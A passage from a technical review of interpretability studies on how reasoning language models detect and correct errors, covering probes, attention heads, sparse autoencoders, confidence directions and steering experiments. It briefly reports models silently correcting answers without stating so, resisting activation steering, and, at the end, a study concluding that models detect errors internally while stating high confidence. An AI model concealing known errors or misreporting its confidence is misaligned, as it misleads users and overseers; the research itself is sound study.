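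where the weights m depend on the input. In each layer, Lee and colleagues picked the 50 vectors most similar to the probe's direction for "solved" and the 50 most similar to its direction for "not solved". Many of these vectors have a readable meaning, which one can find by looking up the tokens they promote. Vectors on the "solved" side promote tokens such as "yes", "exactly" and "correctly", and those on the other side promote words for "failed" and "not enough", often in Chinese.

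These vectors contribute to the label but don't determine it. When the researchers set the "solved" vectors to zero after a correct solution, the probability of "this" fell from 0.98 to between 0.51 and 0.70 (the paper gives different values in different places), and "this" remained the most likely token.

Removing the "not solved" vectors as well weakened verification further, even though those vectors should be inactive after a correct solution. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the model's activation function, which gives inactive neurons slightly negative values instead of zero. A small negative multiple of a vector for "incorrect" points away from "incorrect", so these vectors were adding a little support for "this works".

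### Three heads

From the other end, Lee and colleagues looked for heads that connect the attempt to the target. They selected every head that puts at least 10% of its attention on the target number in the prompt when the model has just written the correct result. This gave 33 of the model's 576 heads, all but one of them at or before layer 22. The paper calls them previous-token heads because they attend to a previous occurrence of the current token. (Elsewhere the term usually means heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one.)

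They then scored the 33 heads by how strongly each head's weights would activate the "solved" vectors in later layers, and disabled them one at a time in order of score. Disabling three heads in layer 17 (numbers 10, 11 and 14) was enough to make the model almost always call its correct solution wrong and keep searching. The test used 300 problems that the model had originally solved and recognised as solved, and the heads were switched off whenever it was about to label an attempt. The activations of the "solved" vectors mostly fell to near zero or below, which supports the idea that the heads act through them.

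As a baseline, Lee and colleagues disabled random sets of three heads and averaged the results over five draws. Averaging is better than relying on a single draw, but most random heads do not attend to the target at all. Drawing the sets from the other 30 previous-token heads would show more clearly what is special about the three heads being tested.

In the appendix, Lee and colleagues repeat the search with other ways of ranking the heads and list seven sets, of 3 to 17 heads each, whose removal disabled verification. Head 14 is in all seven sets, and heads 10 and 11 are each in six. The four sets from variants of the original score contain all three heads, and each lists one of the three last. If the lists follow the order of removal, verification in these four cases failed completely only once all three heads were gone. But two of the other sets each leave out one of the three and still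 disabled verification, so removing other heads can have the same effect. Lee and colleagues call the three heads a critical component of verification but do not claim to have found the full circuit.

Lee and colleagues tested whether a few heads are necessary for the verdict, while the head patching in the other study tested whether a few heads are sufficient to change it. Without the heads, the model falls back on "not", so the heads seem to carry evidence of success. This model may not need a separate error signal for a wrong attempt, because the absence of a match is enough.

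### The base model and a general reasoning model

Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment on the original Qwen2.5-3B, with five worked examples in the prompt to teach it the format. Disabling the previous-token heads again stopped verification almost every time, if we count cases where the model first rejected its solution but later accepted it. The three heads from layer 17 had a smaller effect than in the trained model. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened a mechanism the base model already had and concentrated it in fewer heads.

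The result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the model from the opening example about the two-digit number, is more relevant to self-correction. The researchers lowered the attention threshold to 5%, partly to allow for the longer prompt, and found that 552 of the model's 1,920 heads were previous-token heads. They ranked these as before and selected 351, more than a sixth of all the model's heads. With these switched off, the model usually labelled a correct solution as wrong, but then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works."

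Lee and colleagues think this points to a larger verification circuit in the general model, with parts that their intervention missed. A simpler explanation is that the heads themselves caught the error later. They describe switching the heads off when the model is about to write a label. If the heads were working again a few tokens later, they could have detected the false statement that 62 was not 62. Keeping them off for the rest of the solution would distinguish the two explanations. If the model still wrote "Wait" and accepted the solution, some other part of the network must have made the comparison.

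### From matching numbers to checking reasoning

Both studies found heads that compare one written number with another. In one study, the heads compare the sum with the final answer, and in the other, they compare the result of an attempt with the target. Neither mechanism checks the arithmetic in between. Lee and colleagues call their case context-based verification, because the text contains the right value, and distinguish it from verification that depends on general knowledge. They speculate that the second kind uses similar parts of the activation space, but did not test this.

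Comparing numbers could still explain a fair share of the corrections in ordinary chains of thought. In both the opening example and the Llama solution with the wrong overtime rate, the planted number contradicted one given in the problem, so a head that matches numbers could have contributed to the correction. The same may be true of many pairs in the LessWrong experiment, since altering the last number before the cut will often make it differ from an earlier mention. One could split those pairs by whether the correct number appears earlier in the text. If the direction at layer 20 separated the traces only when the correct number had appeared earlier, "inconsistency" would be a better name for the feature than "error".

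The false statement about Tokyo needs a different explanation, because nothing in the prompt contradicts it. The model has to compare the text with something it knows, and that knowledge must be available before the comparison. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) gives evidence that the right answer can be present internally even when the model's output is wrong. On three-digit addition, simple probes could read both the answer the model was about to give and the correct one. Error detectors trained on the same activations were over 90% accurate, and the probes carried over to structured chains of thought for addition-only word problems. But the small models in the other study also had the correct sum in their upper layers and did not use it to check the text.

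It is unclear how far one mechanism could extend beyond arithmetic. VentureBeat's *Meta researchers open the LLM black box to repair flawed AI reasoning* reports that failures in formal logic and in arithmetic leave different patterns in a model's computation, and that a classifier trained to detect one kind does not transfer well to the other.

Reasoning models can get around the timing problem by writing more text before they give a final answer. Suppose a model has written "5 + 8 = 16" twice and then does the calculation again. The upper layers produce 13, the model writes it down, and on the next forward pass the number is available even to the lowest layers. A consistency head can then compare 13 with 16. Writing the result has much the same effect as the intervention that copied activations from layer 22 to layer 1.

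If reasoning models catch repeated errors this way, the mismatch appears only after the model recalculates, so something earlier must trigger the recalculation. If that trigger is only a habit of double-checking, a model could learn to recheck more often without getting better at comparing the results. Something similar happened when Yu (2025) trained very small transformers with reinforcement learning in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*. The transformers reflected frequently and did better on problems like those in training, but the training mainly improved their use of shallow statistical patterns and did not reliably reduce their verification errors.

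## Telling error detection from a readiness to write "Wait"

The layer-20 direction in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B might represent mistakes, as the LessWrong post concludes, but it might also represent low confidence, a general tendency to reconsider, or just the word "Wait". Steering could give much the same result in all four cases, so telling them apart requires testing on text where the four explanations predict different results.

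A feature that detects errors should be active on wrong steps and inactive on correct ones, whatever the model writes next. The best evidence for such a feature would be high activity on errors the model then ignores and low activity on correct steps it then rechecks.

A low-confidence signal should rise on hard or unfamiliar steps even when they are correct, and stay low on mistakes the model makes confidently. Steering along it should also change how the model rates its chance of being right.

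A direction that represents an urge to reconsider should become more active before the model changes course or double-checks a right answer, even when it opens with "Hmm" or "Let me go back" instead of "Wait". It should be less active on errors that the model passes over. A direction for the token "Wait" itself should point towards that token's unembedding vector, make the model repeat the word when amplified, and not become more active before corrections that open with other words.

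A model could also have several of these signals in sequence. If detecting an error lowers its confidence, and low confidence makes it reconsider, the signals will all rise after most errors, and a difference in means will mix them.

### Features that stand for the word

Much of the evidence about the token itself comes from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that translates an activation a into a long list of features f, nearly all of them zero at any given token, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

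f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc), a′ = W_dec f + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the difference between a and a′ plus a penalty on the total activity of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the residual stream. Researchers guess what a feature means from the texts that activate it most. Unlike a difference in means, this method does not require researchers to choose a contrast in advance.

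A crosscoder can do the same for two models. It takes both models' activations on the same text, produces a single list of features, and rebuilds each model's activation with a separate decoder. If a feature's vector is long in one decoder and close to zero in the other, only one of the models uses it. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 32,768 features on layer 15 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model.

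They then ranked the features by their effect on the word "wait". Each text stopped just before the word, and the outcome M was the total probability of its variants ("Wait", "wait" and so on) as the next token. To estimate how much M would fall if feature j were zero at the last token, they used the same shortcut as in attribution patching:

m̂ⱼ = fⱼ (vⱼ · ∇M),

where fⱼ is the feature's activity and vⱼ its direction in the reasoning model. They call this latent attribution patching ("latent" is another word for an SAE or crosscoder feature). After averaging over 620 texts, they kept the 50 features that raised the probability of "wait" most and the 50 that lowered it most.

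The researchers steered with each of these features while the model continued its solution to one problem, which asked for three primes that add up to 100. Steering with many of the promoting features quickly produced "WaitWait" or "wait wait wait", and steering against them removed the word. Their best guess is that these features contribute directly to the token, but they could not tell whether the features also trigger any reasoning.

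The features that suppress "wait" had more varied effects. Some made the model return to its initial approach, express uncertainty or wrap up its answer. When the model returns to its initial approach, it reconsiders its work even though the feature makes "wait" less likely. Reconsidering is therefore partly separate from writing "wait", and a search that measures only the probability of "wait" will misclassify some of the features that lead to reconsideration.

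Promoting "wait" more did not improve correction, either. On 100 competition problems, steering the first 100 tokens with one promoting feature lowered accuracy from 81% to 61%, while three suppressing features left it between 79% and 84%. All four made the typical solution 21% to 45% longer. These results don't show whether any feature responds to mistakes, because the researchers selected texts that led up to "wait", whether or not they contained errors.

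There is also reason to expect SAEs to find the word more easily than the reasoning that accompanies it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that the penalty on feature activity favours anything that lies along one direction. In their simplified model, the feature directions are perpendicular, and a penalty of strength λ shrinks each feature by λ/2 and sets any smaller than λ/2 to zero. If λ is 1, a word cue with a strength of 4 along one direction is reduced to 3.5. A reasoning process with the same total strength, spread evenly over 100 directions, has a strength of 0.4 along each, so the penalty sets it to zero.

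Ma and colleagues tested real SAE features in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text and inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into the web text. This alone raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it did so for 77 of the 100 features on one dataset and 59 on the other.

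For features that passed this test, another language model wrote non-reasoning texts designed to activate them and paraphrases of reasoning designed not to activate them. None of the 248 features tested this way passed this second test.

The tests are strict, and a feature for reconsidering might reasonably respond to an inserted "wait", since the word suggests that someone is reconsidering. The second stage also searched for counterexamples for up to ten rounds, which can show that a feature fails but not how often. The features were candidates for reasoning in general rather than error detection, but the paraphrase test applies well to both. A feature that detects the error in "5 + 8 = 16" should also detect it in "adding eight to five gives sixteen".

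### A direction from the base model

Not every direction that promotes "Wait" points towards the word. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a counterexample in the same distilled Llama model. They had GPT-4o mark the sentences in 300 solutions where the model backtracked, meaning that it abandoned its current line of reasoning for another. They then computed

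v = mean activation shortly before backtracking − mean activation over all the texts.

The direction worked best when it came from layer 10 activations between 13 and 8 tokens before the backtracking sentence, which is usually where the previous sentence begins.

They computed this direction once from the reasoning model's activations and once from the base model's, running Llama-3.1-8B on the same solutions. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Steering with either one made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but did not have this effect on the base model.

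To check whether the directions simply promote words like "wait", the researchers used the logit lens, which multiplies a direction by the model's final matrix to show which tokens it promotes directly. The base model's layer-10 direction did not promote "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did, but they steered the model less effectively. The layer-10 direction must therefore act through later components. The base model already represents whatever this direction encodes, so reasoning training seems to have given an existing representation a new effect.

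This is good evidence that the direction doesn't just encode the token "Wait", but it does not favour error detection over the other possibilities, because GPT-4o marked changes of approach as backtracking, as well as corrections. In the paper's printed solution, about an ant walking along the edges of a cube, the model considers unfolding the cube, writes that this "might complicate things", and then writes "wait, another approach", although it has made no mistake at that point. The comment about complicating things is also in the sentence just before the backtracking, where the researchers measure activations, so the direction may partly encode hedging already visible in the text.

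The direction would also make a poor detector. When Ward and colleagues used it as a probe, it was active in a wide range of contexts. The model sometimes backtracked when the direction was inactive and sometimes didn't when it was active. They suspect it is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking. In a post about the same work, they add that they investigated whether the direction represents something like uncertainty but got no clear result.

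In one of their control experiments, adding random noise to the activations also increased the use of "Wait", though much less than adding the direction did, and the text seemed to remain coherent. Some of the effect of steering may therefore come from the disturbance alone, which makes a random control like the one suggested for the clamping experiment more important.

### Confidence and commitment

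The clearest test of low confidence is in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026), which examines three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models at sentences where the model proposes an answer and could stop. Between 84% and 89% of the solutions contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed that answer about five to nine times on average. So reconsidering a proposed answer usually did not change it.

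The researchers computed two directions. For the confidence direction, they added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" after a proposed answer and calculated the expected rating from the model's probabilities for the digits. They then took the average activation for high ratings and subtracted the average for low ones. For the commitment direction, they took the average activation at the model's final proposals and subtracted the average at proposals after which it continued.

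They steered along each direction at a single token. The table shows the resulting changes in the probability that the next word is a backtracking word, such as "Wait" or "But", and in the confidence rating. The first number in each cell is for subtracting the direction and the second is for adding it.

| Model | Direction | Backtracking probability | Confidence rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | confidence | +0.36 / −0.22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
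| Olmo 3 32B | commitment | +0.26 / −0.30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B | confidence | +0.42 / −0.22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | commitment | +0.40 / −0.24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | confidence | +0.40 / −0.34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | commitment | +0.43 / −0.38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

The confidence and commitment directions have nearly the same effect on backtracking probabilities, but they are nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03 around the layers where the confidence direction works best. Only the confidence direction has a large effect on the rating, and its positive effect looks small partly because many ratings were already close to 9. The two directions also differ under the logit lens. In Olmo, the two ends of the confidence direction promote words like "flawless" and "questionable", while the negative end of the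 commitment direction promotes "However" and "But".

The commitment direction seems to affect the model's tendency to continue or stop, and may partly represent the words themselves. Low confidence is a separate cause of backtracking in these models, at least under steering. The same two measurements would help interpret the layer-20 direction. If raising it also lowered the model's stated confidence in correct answers, it would look less like a readiness to write "Wait", though it could still represent low confidence rather than error.

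Cheng and colleagues caution that models may use the confidence direction less when they are not being steered. In text generated without steering, the projection onto this direction correlated with whether the model stopped in Olmo (0.49) and Qwen (0.64), but not in the distilled DeepSeek model (0.00). The projection did correlate with the probability of a backtracking word in all three. Models also sometimes stop without being confident, after generating text about how long they have spent on the problem.

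Continuous steering gives some idea of what share of backtracking corrects errors. When the researchers raised confidence from a mid-solution answer onwards, the models wrote 1,323 fewer tokens on average with little loss of accuracy, so most of the omitted text was apparently not needed to fix mistakes. But some backtracking was useful, because weak steering from the start reduced Olmo's score on a set of hard competition problems from 80.8% to 75.8%.

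### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked in Qwen3-8B for an estimate of whether the model is on the right track. This estimate would be similar to value in reinforcement learning, which is the reward one can expect from a situation. They built a direction for it from text unrelated to mathematical mistakes.

The value axis comes from 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash. The player receives +1 or −1 after each attempt and eventually discovers the rule. In one example, the first paragraph the player writes after the discovery is "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it," and the dash secures the reward. The value axis is the average activation after the criterion is met minus the average before it. Both halves belong to a successful answer, so the contrast contains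 no reasoning error.

The axis nevertheless predicts backtracking on competition mathematics problems. Solutions that contained phrases such as "Wait" or "Let me reconsider" had lower projections than those that did not, even when compared at the same distance from the start. The projection fell sharply just before backtracking began. Steering towards high value reduced backtracking, and steering towards low value increased it.

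Steering also changed the model's answers when the researchers asked whether a partial solution would turn out to be correct or incorrect. Steering toward high value produced more "yes" answers when they asked if it would be correct and fewer when they asked if it would be incorrect, so the axis does not simply promote the word "yes".

The results on code are the most useful for judging error detection. The researchers took 225 correct programs and damaged each in four ways: inserting logical bugs, introducing syntax errors, shuffling the lines, or replacing the variable names with single letters. The originals had a higher average projection than the altered versions in every category. The gap was largest for shuffled lines, at 1.05 standard deviations, followed by renamed variables, at 0.69. Programs with bugs or syntax errors were harder to distinguish from the originals.

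Replacing variable names does not make a program wrong, so a signal that responds more to poor names than to bugs is not an error detector in the strict sense. It could be responding to how unfamiliar the code looks, although it may well respond to errors too.

In a more direct test, the researchers trained copies of the model to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "keyboard", when choosing from a list. This raised the word's position on the value axis. When told to use their preferred words as variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, much as they did when steered towards high value. The words had no bearing on correctness, but using them apparently changed how confidently the models worked.

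Part of the axis may encode position, because the tokens after the criterion always come later in each paragraph than those before it. Jiang and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.95 on new criteria, but that test compares the same two parts of a paragraph, so it cannot rule this out. The effects on stated confidence and backtracking are harder to explain by position, but they come mostly from one 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers also acknowledge that other ways of constructing the axis would be equally reasonable.

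Researchers could use this method to examine the LessWrong result. They would build a value axis w of length 1 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and subtract the part of the error direction v̂ that lies along it:

v_rest = v̂ − (v̂ · w) w.

If v_rest no longer separated error traces from error-free ones, the original direction would mostly represent how well things were going in general. If v_rest still separated them, the original direction would contain something more specific, though not necessarily a response to errors.

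### When the text triggers the correction

The next experiment interfered with the model's activations rather than its text. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B simple questions while adding the direction of an unrelated SAE feature at every token. In one case, they asked how to calculate probability while steering with a feature for body positions. The model began by explaining standing, sitting and lying down, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a better answer while the steering continued.

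Llama-3.3-70B, which is not a reasoning model, explicitly restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8% it restarted and improved. Without steering, the tested models produced no restarts in 7,892 responses. At first sight, the model seems to detect a disturbance in its activations.

To find the components responsible, the researchers compared questions paired with their correct answers against questions paired with answers to other questions. They identified 26 SAE features. The average activity of these features was 4.4 times as high in off-topic passages that the model later corrected as in responses that needed no correction. Setting all 26 to zero reduced the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%. When random features with similar activity were removed instead, the rate was 7.9%, so the reduction seems specific to the 26 features.

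What these features represent is less clear. The researchers originally called them off-topic detectors, but now use the more cautious name "self-correction-associated latents". About half of them are more active in off-topic text than in on-topic text, and the rest are equally active or less active. On 20 new questions, removing either group alone seemed to reduce restarts. The sizes of these effects are uncertain, because each condition had about 240 responses and 11 to 23 of them contained restarts. Still, if all the features were simply off-topic detectors, removing the second group should not reduce restarts.

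In the most important control, McKenzie and colleagues placed the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses at the start of new responses and let the model continue without steering. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of these corrections improved the answer. On the same questions with steering throughout, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases, and about half of the corrections improved the answer. The steered rate is low partly because the researchers needed long off-topic openings, which excluded responses that the model had corrected early.

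Reading the off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering itself. This is consistent with error detection in a chain of thought, where the mistake is also in the text, and the model must still compare an off-topic passage with the question somewhere to react to it. But the control exposes a problem for every steering experiment in this section. Steering can make the text slightly odd, and the model may then write "Wait" because of the odd text rather than because the direction represents a reason to stop. The noise in Ward and colleagues' control could have had this effect.

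The same applies to the observation that the full DeepSeek-R1 returns to its original behaviour under strong steering. Goodfire suggests this happens because the steering confuses the model, which implicitly recognises its confusion, but this is only a working hypothesis. Goodfire's SAEs for the model contain features associated with backtracking, but its report includes no test of whether they respond to errors. Copying the text produced under steering into an unsteered run would be a useful first check.

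Two further results show that a model can restart more often without getting better at correcting itself. Instructing Llama-3.3-70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed at about half. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on written examples of self-correction also produced more restarts without a higher success rate. A greater readiness to write "Wait" would produce the same pattern, so a direction that only raises the number of corrections is weak evidence of better error detection.

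### A test set for specificity

These studies don't settle what the layer-20 direction represents, because none of them compares a candidate direction on errors and all the alternatives at once. A researcher could do this with four kinds of text, plus ordinary correct steps as a baseline, measuring the projection in each case before the model has written anything in response. The table shows the projection expected under each interpretation, relative to the baseline.

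| Text | Error detector | Low confidence | Urge to reconsider | Token "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real error that the model leaves uncorrected | high | high if the model is unsure | low | low |
| Correct step that the model rechecks with "Wait" | low | high if the model is unsure | high | high |
| Unusual but correct step that the model accepts | low | probably high | low | low |
| Error that the model corrects without "Wait" | high | usually high | high | low |

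The uncorrected errors should come from the model's own solutions, because inserted ones tend to be too easy to detect. The labelling instructions in *AbductionBench* (2026) suggest a way to find them. A language model reads all the steps of a solution and marks contradictions, separating those later acknowledged in the solution from those that never are. People should check a sample of these labels before anyone looks at the activations, given how unstable such labels were in Jia and Mu's study.

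This group should contain only errors after which "Wait" was improbable, since a sampled text can lack the word by chance. Silent bypasses should be a separate category, because the model may have detected the error. Jia and Mu's bypass label misses bypasses that a later mistake spoils, so these would need a separate check.

Choosing errors after which the model gives "Wait" a low probability makes the test conservative. If an error detector makes the model write "Wait", the detector is weakest on these errors. A high projection on them would therefore be strong evidence for error detection, but a low one would not refute it.

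Rechecks of correct steps are easy to collect. In the three models that Cheng and colleagues studied, a backtracking word followed at least half of the proposed answers that were not final. The researcher would keep the cases where the answer was right and did not change, and compare them with correct proposed answers that the model did not recheck.

Unusual but correct steps need more care, because they must be as surprising to the model as the errors are. They could use a valid but rare method, unfamiliar notation or, as in the value-axis experiment, meaningless variable names. Control pairs with an altered but still correct number would also work. Each should be paired with an error whose tokens had a similar probability.

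The list of phrases that Jiang and colleagues used, which includes "Hold on", "On second thought" and "I made a mistake", is a reasonable starting point for labeling corrections without "Wait". Some corrections will contain no such phrase, so the labels should also cover sentences that simply replace a wrong number. Models can also revise an answer without words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examines models that reason by updating internal states instead of writing text. In 32% of cases, such a model settled on one answer for at least three steps, then switched to another and kept it.

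A study should report a separate AUROC for each of the four comparisons, since a pooled score could be high just because one group is large and easy. With 200 texts on each side of a comparison, an AUROC at chance has a standard error of about 0.03, so 0.60 would be clearly above chance. The errors should also include wrong arithmetic, misread questions and false facts, with a separate result for each.

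Because confidence, surprise and the probability of a correction will never match perfectly between groups, it is also worth fitting a simple model to all the texts:

s = β₀ + β_E E + β_C C + β_U U + β_W W.

Here s is the projection, E is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, C is the model's stated confidence, U is how improbable the step was, and W is the log-odds that the next sentence opens with any of the correction phrases. For an error detector, β_E should be clearly positive. But detecting an error may itself lower C and raise W, in which case including them hides part of the real effect. Researchers should estimate β_E both with and without C and W. If it is positive only without them, the data cannot show whether the direction detects errors and acts through low confidence, or only represents low confidence.

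## Testing whether the signal drives correction

A direction could pass every comparison in that test set and still have no effect on corrections. Two papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about this. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues add a "critique vector" to the activations of reasoning models, which then find and repair more errors. Yuan and colleagues tried four ways of using an error signal to improve a model's answers, with little or no success. The two groups studied different kinds of errors and intervened in nearly opposite ways, so both results could be right.

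### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Phan and colleagues studied three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models and Qwen3-4B. For each problem, GPT-5 wrote the opening of a chain of thought, ending with a false calculation, and the model continued from there. In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. After the inserted "3 + 4 = 6", the 32-billion-parameter model subtracted 6 from 16 and calculated in its thinking that Janet earns $20. Its final answer used 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the correct $18, without mentioning the change.

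The researchers call this hidden self-correction. It occurred in 55% to 78% of the GSM8K cases for the distilled R1 models, which corrected the error openly in fewer than 6%. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the hidden rate was 41% to 59%. Qwen3-4B more often corrected the error within its thinking, in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH500. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain hidden self-correction, because its rate was still 49% to 72% on GSM8K problems rewritten with new numbers and names.

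However, the model could reach the right answer without detecting the error. It works through the egg problem again from the start in its final answer, and recalculating every sum would give 3 + 4 = 7 whether or not it had detected that the 6 was wrong. The researchers ran several variants to test this explanation. The table shows the rate of hidden self-correction on GSM8K in each.

| Model | Original experiment | Thinking closed right after the error | Question removed | Answer begins "Based on my thinking above" |
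|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.1% | 80.5% | 12.1% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55.1% | 67.3% | 41.4% | 31.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 77.4% | 77.6% | 62.0% | 55.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.0% | 80.1% | 66.8% | 62.6% |

Removing the question was meant to show that the model does not just solve the problem again. But in the printed example, the chain of thought still contains the numbers 3, 4 and 16, so the model can redo the sum without seeing the question. Recovery is also highest when the thinking stops right after the error, which leaves the model to do most of the work in its final answer. A model that recalculates whatever it can would explain these results at least as well as a hidden detector would.

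One could distinguish the two explanations by using sums too long to do in a single step, because the model would then have to write out any recalculation. A model with a detector should recalculate more often after a wrong result than after a right one.

Recovery is much rarer when the model makes the mistake itself. In ordinary GSM8K runs, 0.2% to 1.9% of all traces gave a right answer after the thinking ended in a wrong conclusion, but most traces contain no error to recover from. Among traces whose thinking ended in a wrong conclusion, the recovery rate is about 5% to 11%. For the 8-billion-parameter model, for example, 1.9% of all traces recovered from a wrong conclusion and 15.6% did not, which gives a rate of 11%.

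Phan and colleagues suggest that models do not use their critique ability unless someone inserts an error. A simpler explanation for the difference between inserted and natural errors is that models recalculate the answer. Most inserted errors are in problems the models can solve, since their unaltered thinking was right on 82% to 96% of GSM8K. Natural errors occur in the remaining problems, where a second attempt is likely to fail too.

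### What the critique vector contrasts

To compute the vector, the researchers ran 1,000 GSM8K training questions with and without an inserted error. They kept pairs in which both final answers were right but the thinking reached the right conclusion only in the run without the error. At each layer, they averaged the activations over the final answer's tokens and took the difference in means between the two sets of runs.

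Keeping only right answers is sensible because it prevents the vector from simply encoding whether the answer is correct, but the two kinds of run still differ in other ways. One kind contains an opening by GPT-5 and a series of wrong numbers, and its final answer contradicts its thinking. A linear probe separated the two kinds with an AUROC of at least 0.998 in every model. On GSM8K, the separation was already high in the first few layers, which is too early for much evaluation of an argument, so at least some of the separation probably comes from the different text.

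Phan and colleagues address this objection with two further tests in an appendix. In the first, they applied the same probe to runs where the model had not recovered from an inserted error. The probe classified 64% to 68% of these runs as recovered, compared with about 99% or more of the runs that had recovered. They describe the lower rate as close to the 50% expected from random guessing and conclude that the probe detects recovery.

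The probe was trained to separate recovered runs from intact ones, and it almost never confuses the two. If it responded only to recovery, it should classify unrecovered runs as intact, so the right baseline is close to zero rather than the rate expected from random guessing. It instead classifies about two thirds of unrecovered runs as recovered, which suggests that much of what it detects is corrupted reasoning. The gap between two thirds and 99% shows that recovery matters too.

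They then trained a new probe to separate recovered from unrecovered runs. It reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86 to 0.96 on MATH500. Corruption alone cannot produce this result, because all the runs contained an inserted error. However, the activations come from the final answer, after the model has written the corrected numbers or repeated the wrong ones, so the probe may be detecting the outcome of the correction rather than its cause. Measuring the activations just before the answer begins would avoid this problem. The steering vector also comes from the original contrast, so the new probe's results provide little evidence about what that vector contains.

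Under the logit lens, the critique vector promotes "Nope" and "wrongly" in Qwen3-4B and "Wait" and "However" in the 32-billion-parameter R1 model. These examples come from layers 29 and 57, but the researchers steered at layers 21 and 44. Ward and colleagues had found that directions from later layers promoted such words directly, while an earlier direction that was more effective did not. The words promoted at layers 29 and 57 may therefore be a poor description of the vectors used for steering.

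### What steering with it changes

In the steering experiments, Phan and colleagues added α times the vector at a single layer, with α between −1 and 1. They first gave the models written solutions and asked for the number of the first wrong step. On ProcessBench, where people have marked the errors, α = 1 raised the share of errors found by about 5 percentage points in all four models. In one arithmetic example from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Mistake, the unsteered 32-billion-parameter model checked and accepted the sum 7 + 2 + 20 = 30. With steering, it wrote "Wait, hold on!" and found that the sum should be 29.

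Accuracy on all ProcessBench solutions, including those without errors, rose by 1.8 to 2.5 points. This gain is smaller partly because steering sometimes made a model reject a correct solution. Reporting d′ would show how much of the improvement comes only from a greater tendency to flag errors.

Steering has a larger effect on inserted errors. On GSM8K-Error, the set of GSM8K problems with GPT-5's false openings, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with α = 1 and fell to slightly above 50% with α = −1. The researchers also forced the models to keep thinking by adding "Wait" each time the models tried to stop. This raised accuracy, and steering raised it further no matter how many times the word had been added. The vector therefore seems to do more than supply a correction token.

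This is good evidence that the vector affects how models handle inserted errors, but it's less clear which part of the vector is responsible. The control used the input embedding of the word "wrong", which had small and inconsistent effects. The description doesn't mention scaling the embedding to the length of the critique vector, so the control may have changed the activations less. A vector of equal length computed from harmless GPT-5 openings would be a more informative control.

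Harm from negative steering is weaker evidence that the signal drives correction than gains from positive steering, since many disturbances make a model worse. A vector computed from MATH problems instead of GSM8K lowered the accuracy of the two largest models on harder ProcessBench problems by 16 and 20 points at α = −1. At its best positive setting, it raised accuracy by only about 5 points.

The paper also reports results on ordinary benchmarks, where nobody had inserted an error. Positive steering improved accuracy in 7 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, left it unchanged in 7 and lowered it in 2. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B fell from 71.3% to 70.3% on GSM8K, and Qwen3-4B fell from 93.0% to 92.8% on MATH500. The paper describes "consistent gains", but these results are more mixed. Several of the gains are on competition sets of 30 problems, where one more correct answer raises accuracy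 by 3.3 points.

Among ordinary benchmarks with more than 30 problems, the largest gain from steering was for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 57.7% to 62.9%. But the same model had solved about 96% of GSM8K in the paper's earlier experiment without steering. The steering runs used a higher sampling temperature, which seems unlikely to explain a difference of almost 40 points. Steering may have partly offset a problem with the test setup.

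### A signal that appears before the error

Yuan and colleagues started with errors that models made on their own. They had models solve 100 problems from MATH-500 and trained a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of each trace to predict whether the answer was wrong. On 200 separate problems, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.956 for Qwen2.5-3B but only 0.737 for Qwen2.5-7B. It reached 0.852 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model from the LessWrong experiment and the only reasoning model in the study.

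When asked to rate their confidence out of 5, the models gave wrong traces an average of 4.55 and correct ones 4.87, so the ratings gave little sign of the errors. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors internally and conceal them.

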